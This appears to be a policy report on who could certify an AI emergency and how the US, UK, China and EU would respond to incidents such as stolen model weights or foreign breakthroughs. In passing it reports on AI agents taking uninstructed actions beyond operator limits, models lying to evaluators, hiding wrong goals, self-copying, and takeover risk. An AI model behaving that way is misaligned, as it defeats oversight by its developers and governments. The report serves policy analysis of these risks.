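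The National Security Agency (NSA) has long experience of breaking into computers. In June the president ordered a voluntary programme, led by the NSA, to test the offensive cyber abilities of frontier models before release. Intelligence agencies may also be the first to learn that a foreign government has stolen a model's weights. But these agencies are less suited to judging whether a model could help someone make a virus. Outsiders would also find it hard to check their conclusions.

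On 16 October, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling AI incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. This definition would be useful because a fact-finder could often tell from logs whether an event meets it. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the Fable 5 jailbreak, in which people directed what the model did. The practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary.

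Private verifiers could supplement the government's staff. The Great American AI Act would let the Center grant and revoke their licenses and set rules on conflicts of interest. Without such rules, Bullock expects auditors paid by AI companies to compete to cause those companies the least trouble. He sees this risk in Illinois, where the company pays its auditor and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. In October, California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A periodic audit cannot certify an emergency within hours, but an auditor who already knows a company's systems could interpret its logs much faster than a newcomer.

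*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes stationing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It also proposes a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats. In one of its scenarios, a company's employees see the danger but do not know which officials to contact, and its evaluators do not believe they could tell if the model were lying to them. Government inspectors would have the same difficulty detecting lies, so better access would not always produce a firm answer.

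Federal testers could probably confirm a model's dangerous cyber ability within days if the company cooperated. If it refused, officials would have to rely on subpoenas or the information-gathering powers in the Defense Production Act, and the company could contest their demands while the model kept running.

### Conflicts of interest

A developer has a financial reason to keep damaging evidence private. Its employees could supply that evidence, but they need protection from retaliation. Bullock prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover staff who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken the law. The Great American AI Act would protect only people who report a violation of federal law, which is a serious gap because building a very dangerous model can be legal.

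The government has its own reasons to avoid finding that an emergency exists. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that Trump has rejected calls for new regulation and prioritised staying ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist. Bullock writes that Howard Lutnick, who as Commerce Secretary would decide under the FRONTIER Act, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

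Even so, this administration quickly cut off Fable 5 but took no comparable public action over the Hugging Face attack. The facts and the available laws differed, so the contrast does not prove favouritism. But an independent finding in each case would have made favouritism easier to rule out. Such findings would guard against missed emergencies and against orders aimed at a company that officials dislike.

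Experts without ties to the industry are scarce. Paul Christiano led safety work at the Center from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast as they can. Few people are better qualified to assess a dangerous model, but he should not vote on whether to restrict OpenAI or one of its competitors. A ban on all industry ties would exclude too many people like him. Requiring experts to disclose their interests and step aside from cases that affect them would be more practical.

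### What the accord and the Super Intelligence Force can decide

Neither of the White House's main AI initiatives since September creates a certifier. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, six companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The accord is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring, it says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

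The accord also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An auditor who discovered a serious danger would report it to the company's board, and the published summaries mention no duty to tell the government. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but safety and public trust also require government involvement.

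The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has more access to power. Jay Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Under its charter, they are to plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing overregulation, and to recommend improvements to the government's response "under existing authorities", as quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*.

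The force can therefore advise the president to declare an emergency, but nothing in its published mandate lets it declare one itself or order a company to stop a model. Its leaders keep the powers of their own offices, so Ferguson's commission, for example, could investigate a developer that misled its customers about safety.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The force also adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

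Michael's task is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but no federal law requires such reports. If the system works, it could give a future certifier its first evidence.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors have no general power to certify an emergency.

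### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do so. The national emergency he had declared in 1950 was still in force, but no statute authorised the seizure. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it.

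Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard guide to presidential power. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. An order to stop training a model in the United States, with no statute behind it, would probably be in the uncertain category. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, with its exclusive procedure, a president who ignored that procedure would be in the weakest position. An order to stop training is less drastic than seizing a factory, but the government would still need legal authority for it.

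The 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, concerned how broadly a president can interpret an existing statute. On 20 February the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets the president "regulate" imports, and the majority held that this word does not include a power to tax. Three of the six justices added that Congress must clearly authorise a power of such economic importance before a president can claim it. The Court did not decide whether Trump's declared emergencies were real.

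The ruling leaves IEEPA's power to block or prohibit transactions in place, so it would not prevent the president from cutting off foreign access to a model. But it makes stretching the Act into a general power over American AI companies riskier. The government would have to show a foreign threat and a foreign interest, as the Act requires, and overcome an exemption for "informational materials", which federal judges relied on in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption covers a model's answers, or even its weights.

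A foreign-only order could still shut a model down for everyone, as the June order did. That order was based on export-control law, so the tariff ruling does not settle whether it was legal. A judge who suspected that a foreign-only order was really meant to stop domestic use might still apply the tariff ruling's caution about reading the law broadly.

### Should a governor act alone?

Governors have practical reasons to want their own power to certify an AI emergency. They can act within hours, and many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include "man-made" events. At a recent conference that Frazier attended, one laboratory employee speculated that AI agents could take hospitals offline. If that happened, patients would need help from their state whether or not the federal government had acted. California's governor would have unusual influence because OpenAI and Anthropic are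 based in San Francisco.

Frazier accepts that a governor might need emergency powers in rare cases. In the Cato Institute article, he expresses concern that legislatures wrote the laws granting these powers for floods, fires and enemy attacks. He wants the laws to specify which tools apply to AI incidents and to exclude the most sweeping ones, such as taking private property. He also wants a declaration to lapse quickly unless the legislature approves it.

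He cites COVID-19 as a warning about waiting too long to set limits. Two states restricted their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

Frazier demands independent findings, but says his reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. Both are possible only if a technical body can report within hours or the governor begins with ordinary powers. Most states would struggle to assemble such a body. Bullock writes that Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for this work, so states would probably have to share experts or borrow federal ones.

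Another difficulty is that a model's users and the data centres that run it may be in many states, and the Constitution limits how far one state can burden commerce in the others. Two governors could give a company conflicting orders. A company that could not reliably tell where its users were might obey one governor by shutting the model down nationwide.

A governor has a stronger case for controlling how AI is used within the state. If agents were attacking hospitals, the governor could tell state-run hospitals to disconnect the affected systems and send the National Guard's cyber specialists to help. The governor could do both before anyone knew which company's model was responsible.

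## How do the United Kingdom, China and the European Union define the threshold?

British law defines "emergency" in some detail, while American law has no definition and leaves the judgement to the president. Chinese law sorts emergencies by type and severity. The European Union regulates AI models as products on its market, so it can restrict a dangerous one without declaring an emergency.

### The United Kingdom's emergency law

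Britain's general emergency law is the *Civil Contingencies Act* (2004). Parliament passed it after the foot-and-mouth epidemic among farm animals in 2001, according to BASW's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, training material for social workers. The Act recognises three kinds of emergency:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare;
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment;
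- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

A threat to one place is enough for local planning, but emergency powers require a threat to the United Kingdom, one of its four nations or a region. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, property damage, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, or to communications, transport or health services. An AI system attacking hospitals could therefore qualify, as could one that had not yet attacked, because a threat of serious damage is enough.

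Ministers must meet further conditions before they can issue emergency regulations, which are temporary laws. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or limit its effects, and the need must be urgent. There must also be a risk that existing law would be too weak or too slow. Police can already investigate hacking, for example, so ministers would have to explain why that was not enough.

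The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if involving the monarch would cause serious delay. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires whoever makes them to be satisfied that they are appropriate, "in due proportion" to the emergency and compatible with human rights. Within those limits, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including allowing property to be seized and banning specified activities. A minister could probably use them to make a data centre disconnect its computers.

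British emergency regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. They lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. An American declaration lasts a year and needs no vote. British ministers did not use their emergency powers even for COVID-19, relying instead on public-health law and a new statute, so it is uncertain how judges would apply the conditions to AI.

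### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel (2026), a Labour MP, proposed a power specifically for AI in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. The amendment would have let the government make regulations giving a Secretary of State, a senior minister, power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run.

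The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a network covered by the bill had been compromised, that an AI system run by a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk requires a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

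This trigger can be met before anyone dies, but only after a network has been compromised, so a dangerous test result alone would not meet it. It covers both people who use AI to attack and systems that act by themselves, whereas the American AI Kill Switch Act focuses on what a model does that its developer did not intend.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order and try to arrange a debate in each House. Sobel's text gives operators an express right to apply to the High Court when officials enforce the rules on shutdown equipment and drills, for example by closing a building. The court could then cancel the measures or award compensation. The text gives no equivalent right against the shutdown order itself, so a company would probably have to use ordinary judicial review, in which judges examine whether a public decision was lawful. The clause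 sets no end date for a shutdown.

The clause had not become law by early December. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it among the new clauses that MPs discussed together on 16 June. MPs finished with the bill that day, and the House of Lords began examining it in detail on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Commons had evidently not adopted the shutdown power, because the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed a similar one in the Lords, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* reports.

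The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports the government's reasoning that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. That is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop an American model. It is weaker when the computers running an attack are in Britain, because turning them off would stop at least that part of the attack.

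On 19 October, UK ministers tabled an amendment to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

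MPs debated the bill with its new AI clause in late November. Miller, the technology chief of a company that monitors AI agents, writes in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the clause applies when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. Companies would not have to report near misses. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. A minister who cannot readily give an example would have trouble applying the clause in an emergency.

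### China's four phases and four levels

China's Emergency Response Law covers sudden events that cause, or may cause, serious harm to society and require an emergency response. It divides these events into four categories: natural disasters, accidents, public-health incidents and "social security" incidents, which include attacks and serious public disorder. AI incidents have no category of their own, so they would probably count as accidents or social security incidents.

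The law divides emergency work into four phases, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, apply to AI:

1. Prevention and preparedness reduces the chance of an emergency and gets plans ready.
2. Monitoring and early warning detects a coming emergency as soon as possible.
3. Response and rescue contains the emergency and limits the harm.
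4. Recovery and reconstruction repairs the damage and improves the plans.

China grades most kinds of emergency as ordinary, relatively major, major or especially major, and its early warnings have four colours, from blue to red. Local governments generally handle smaller events and higher authorities take over larger ones, so officials can begin acting without deciding that the whole country faces a crisis. Only the State Council (China's cabinet) or the national legislature's standing committee can declare a formal state of emergency, which is a separate constitutional step for the most extreme cases.

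Chinese leaders have publicly called for this system to cover AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". In a later white paper on national security, the State Council promised "tiered management" and rapid response. Earlier that year, the national emergency plan had listed AI security among the subjects for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

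In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines follow the same four phases and sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The categories include AI-generated cyberattacks and secret tampering with a model. The guidelines tell companies how to prepare and respond, but give the government no new power to shut down a model.

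Zhang and colleagues propose using developers' capability thresholds in the first two phases. In the prevention phase, each company would publish its thresholds and the safeguards it would add at each one. In the early-warning phase, it would regularly test whether its models were approaching a threshold. These tests would make the abstract call for "early risk warning" specific.

China already requires companies to register certain public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. A national standard lists 31 risks for companies to assess, mostly concerning content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and make a safety framework a condition of registration, but neither is required now. An early draft of the standard did mention models that copy themselves or help make biological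 weapons, so regulators have at least considered those dangers.

The plan would also have little existing practice to build on. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. They cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk tests. Mandatory thresholds would help, but companies that chose their own would be tempted to set them high, as American developers are.

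China can also act without declaring an emergency. In early 2026, regulators quickly restricted OpenClaw, an AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data-security concerns. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete important emails or business data. Restricting an agent in offices the state controls is much easier than recalling it from everyone who has downloaded it, so the episode is limited evidence of how well China could contain a dangerous model.

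### The European Union's market powers

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

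This definition, which requires actual harm, mainly determines what companies must report. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can act against a general-purpose model without waiting for a serious incident.

One route begins with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which is appropriate because the alert starts an investigation without restricting anyone.

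The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce requests to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can demand that a company reduce a risk only if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. For restricting or withdrawing the model, the Act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". It is slightly odd that the Act does not expressly set a higher standard of evidence for the harsher measure, though EU courts would still expect the Commission to justify it.

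Normally the company has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a restriction. The Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent, provided it hears the company soon afterwards. This procedure is part of ordinary product regulation, much like the one for withdrawing unsafe goods. It suspends no other laws and gives the Commission no general power over people or property. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so only a national government, such as France's or Germany's, could declare a state of emergency.

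A voluntary Code of Practice fills some gaps in reporting. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies that follow it should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Such breaches include the theft of model weights, even though a theft that has caused no harm is not a serious incident under the Act. Companies that do not follow the Code must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

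### A stolen model on the first day

Suppose a company discovers that thieves have copied the weights of its most capable model, which can break into well-protected networks by itself. Nobody knows where the copy is, and no one has reported any harm. Suppose also that the company is based in the place whose law applies, or sells its model there.

In Britain, police could investigate the theft of the model as hacking and seek warrants, and the government's cyber agency could warn hospitals and power companies. Ministers could also make emergency regulations, but these would be hard to justify. The theft threatens serious damage, but ministers would also have to show that an emergency had begun or was about to begin, and that existing powers might not be enough. Intelligence that the thieves planned to attack the electricity grid that week could satisfy both conditions. The regulations could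 require British data centres to search for the model and disconnect it.

Sobel's clause would not have helped on the first day, because it requires an AI system to have contributed to the compromise of a network, and in this case people stole an AI system. The clause also applies only to systems that data centres make available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a copy running in secret might never qualify.

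In China, the company would probably have to report the theft within hours under rules on serious cyber incidents. The Emergency Response Law covers events that "may" cause serious harm, so officials could issue a warning and begin preparing without evidence of an attack. If they treated the theft as a social security incident, they could take control of equipment and electricity supplies in a particular area and, with the State Council's approval, restrict network communications there. China's first-day powers are the broadest of the three, and a company there would have the least realistic chance of challenging them in court.

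In the EU, the Commission could demand information from the company at once, and the scientific panel could send an alert. The company would have up to five days to report under the Code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning within 24 hours of a severe incident. However, Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act generally excludes standalone cloud services, which is how companies sell most closed models. National police could investigate the theft under their own laws.

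| | United Kingdom | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the theft meet the threshold? | Arguable until there are signs of an attack | Yes, if officials think it may cause serious social harm | No emergency threshold; an alert needs a concrete risk at EU level |
| Who decides? | Ministers, with Parliament voting within days | Local or national authorities, depending on severity | The Commission |
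| Strongest likely first-day measure | Warrants and warnings; emergency regulations if an attack looks near | Control of equipment and networks in an affected area | Urgent restriction of the company's own model |

Restricting the company's own model would not affect the stolen copy, and it might do harm if security teams were using that model to find and fix flaws the thieves could exploit. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, says similarly of the American bill in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that criminals "can run open or foreign copies no US order can reach".

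An order to data centres would be more useful, since a frontier model needs a lot of computing power to run at scale. British emergency regulations and Chinese law could both support such an order. The EU's AI Act would not clearly do so, because its powers over general-purpose models apply to their providers, and a data centre renting computers to an unknown customer is not a provider.

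## Would a foreign AI breakthrough justify a declaration?

The United States already treats foreign progress in AI as part of a national emergency. On 9 August 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which declared an emergency over advances by "countries of concern" in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The order's annex lists only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a foreign threat. A rival's progress meets that requirement much more easily than an accident at an American laboratory does.

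### The 2023 emergency and two older ones

In the Federal Register's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), Biden found that these countries have long-term strategies for advancing technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber abilities. He also found that some American investment could help them, because investors bring management advice, contacts and prestige as well as money. He cited no particular model, test or incident, so his order is a precedent for declaring an emergency over a trend, without any breakthrough.

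The measures were narrow. The order told the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese technology companies and require reports on others. The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban investment in a Chinese developer of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and require reports on investments in developers of some smaller models. Congress put similar limits into the annual defence act in December 2025, so the investment rules may soon no longer depend on an emergency.

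Biden renewed the emergency in the Federal Register's *Notice of August 6, 2024* (2024), and Trump renewed it in the *Notice of August 6, 2025* (2025). Trump's latest renewal, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026), keeps it in force until 9 August 2027 unless he ends it sooner. That notice largely repeats the 2023 finding, gives no new evidence about Chinese AI, and does not mention AI by name.

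Two older IEEPA emergencies also apply to AI. One, from 2019, covers foreign technology in American communications and computer networks. Trump renewed it in the Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026). The other, from 2015, covers serious cyberattacks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden's message to Congress, explains that his 2023 order on AI safety used this emergency to demand records of foreign customers who rent American computers, including to train large models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the cyber emergency in place.

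A president might not need to declare another emergency, because three are already in force. IEEPA requires a new declaration only for a "new threat". A Chinese model that matched the best American one would probably fall under the 2023 finding, and the 2015 emergency allows sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets by hacking. The case for a new declaration would be strongest if the breakthrough produced an ability that none of the earlier findings describes.

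### Three kinds of breakthrough

People often use "breakthrough" for three different events, each of which requires its own evidence.

- Parity means that a rival's best model performs about as well as the best American one. If the model is public, testers can establish this by giving both models the same tasks.
- A decisive ability would let a rival do something like disable American military networks before anyone could respond. Test scores cannot prove this, because the outcome also depends on American defences. Officials would need evidence of the system in use, from an intrusion or from intelligence, and an exercise showing that the defences would fail.
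- Theft means that a rival has copied the weights of an American model. The evidence would be logs of the copying, or a copy on foreign computers that testers could compare with the original. A thief gets the model at once, but still needs chips to run it and does not gain the skill to build the next one.

Parity is the weakest reason to declare an emergency. It may be bad for the United States, but it can arrive gradually and does not by itself require action within days. Theft is urgent and the easiest of the three to prove afterward, though IEEPA offers only part of the remedy. The president could freeze the thieves' assets, but the statute would not clearly let him require an American laboratory to protect its next model better.

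Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can make it hard to tell whether a foreign lab has stolen capabilities or reached parity. It can raise a model's scores without anyone copying weights, but the model may still fail on harder tasks. The Decoder suggests this weakness may be why Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trails American models on cyberattacks.

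Suspicion of theft is also more common than proof. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. That possibility would be a good reason to inspect the companies' security, but a president would need an identified theft before declaring an emergency on those grounds.

### The DeepSeek alarm

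On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call. Much of the shock was about how little DeepSeek appeared to have spent. It had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, but this figure left out earlier research and the price of the chips.

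Later measurements put R1 close behind the American frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, on which R1 scores 139.3. Another of Epoch AI's tables gives 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and 142.7 for o1, released that December. (Scores vary slightly between Epoch's editions.)

The commentator scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that R1 was about three months behind American models. Counting from o1, the first American model in the comparison to exceed R1's score, gives a lag of 34 days, which is too short because American companies may have reached R1's level earlier. Counting from o1-mini gives 130 days, which is too long. The three-month estimate comes from drawing a straight line between the two American scores.

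In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks, and were much easier to misuse. The center may be biased because the US competes with China, but its conclusion about the lag agrees with Epoch's.

An emergency declared in the week of the stock-market fall would have rested on share prices and a misleading cost figure. The alarm still had some basis, because a Chinese company had come within months of the frontier and given its model away. The company also used relatively little computing power. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the level at which the Treasury's investment ban applies automatically.

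### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its newer comparison found that open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. This estimate probably differs from the four-month average because progress comes in jumps, so the four-month figure is less exact than it sounds.

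The gap in cyber abilities between open-weight and closed models has shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The countries look almost level on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index. This gap is consistent with a lag of several months, because two models can have similar test scores even if one came out half a year later, particularly when both are near the top of the scale.

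If AISI's range held for Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. The estimate is rough, since Astra may have been an unusually large advance. But officials can already expect such a model, and they could use the time to repair vulnerable software instead of waiting to declare an emergency when it arrives.

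All these estimates are seriously limited because they cover only models that testers can use. A Chinese laboratory or military unit might have a better model that it has not released. American companies also keep some models private, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than estimated.

### What the Cold War estimates got wrong

American officials have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated rivals' technology. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past the crowd, circled out of sight and returned, so observers counted some of them twice. American analysts then predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of heavy bombers within a few years. U-2 spy plane flights, which began in 1956, found far fewer than the forecasts implied.

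The "missile gap" followed the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Some American estimates predicted the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had a large lead by then but kept building missiles.

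Both errors came from counting what Soviet factories might produce rather than what they had produced. A similar mistake with AI would be to treat China's supply of chips or engineers as proof that it has built a model nobody has seen.

In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency made the opposite error. It judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. The agency underestimated them partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, had passed the project's secrets to the Soviets. Forecasts that extend the trend in China's own AI research could likewise underestimate its progress if China obtained an American model.

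An American plane collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 within days, and President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September, once scientists had confirmed it. He then sped up work on the hydrogen bomb without declaring a national emergency. Training an AI model leaves no fallout to detect, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the models trained there can do.

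### Speed up or slow down?

Even if officials proved that a foreign breakthrough had occurred, they would still have to choose a response. A president could help American companies build faster or make them stop.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues for speed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Stronger American models can help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. If the lead is only a few months, a one-sided pause could also erase it before anyone solves the safety problems.

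Wiblin argues for slowing the race while models are near human ability, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. He thinks that without this time, companies will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that have the wrong goals and can hide them. He also suggests making companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. This is especially persuasive after a theft, because if an American company sped up without fixing its security, the thief could steal its next model too. Wiblin also supports stricter controls on chip exports, partly as leverage for a treaty with China.

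The disagreement is partly about the source of the danger. Moving fast makes sense if the danger is mainly that China will have the strongest model, but if a sufficiently powerful model would be dangerous in anyone's hands, building it first does not remove the danger.

Under current law, a declaration would be more useful for speeding up domestic AI development than for stopping a domestic training run. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and days later said he would use emergency declarations to get power plants for AI built quickly.

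Declaring an emergency does not commit the government to a consistent policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, while the 2023 emergency was in force, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, which did not require a new emergency declaration.

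Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks, then by bombing data centres if those failed. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think the threat could deter both sides. They oppose a secret American crash programme because China might see it as a bid for dominance. An emergency declaration that launched such a programme could carry the same risk.

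Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND replied that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for this plan. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas the plan requires a country to strike first, on uncertain evidence about a rival's research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that deterrence would need clearer limits, set early enough for a rival to see a violation and respond. Hendrycks answered that deterrence can work without perfect information. That may be true of the threat itself, but a country that mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance could start a war.

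### Could the US–China channel check a claim?

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using its term for AI, and the Chinese government describing one for "AI incidents". Neither statement gives either country inspection rights.

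Bessent expects the talks to cover methods for testing models before release and to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen in November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent also announced an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, which would make it hard to enforce.

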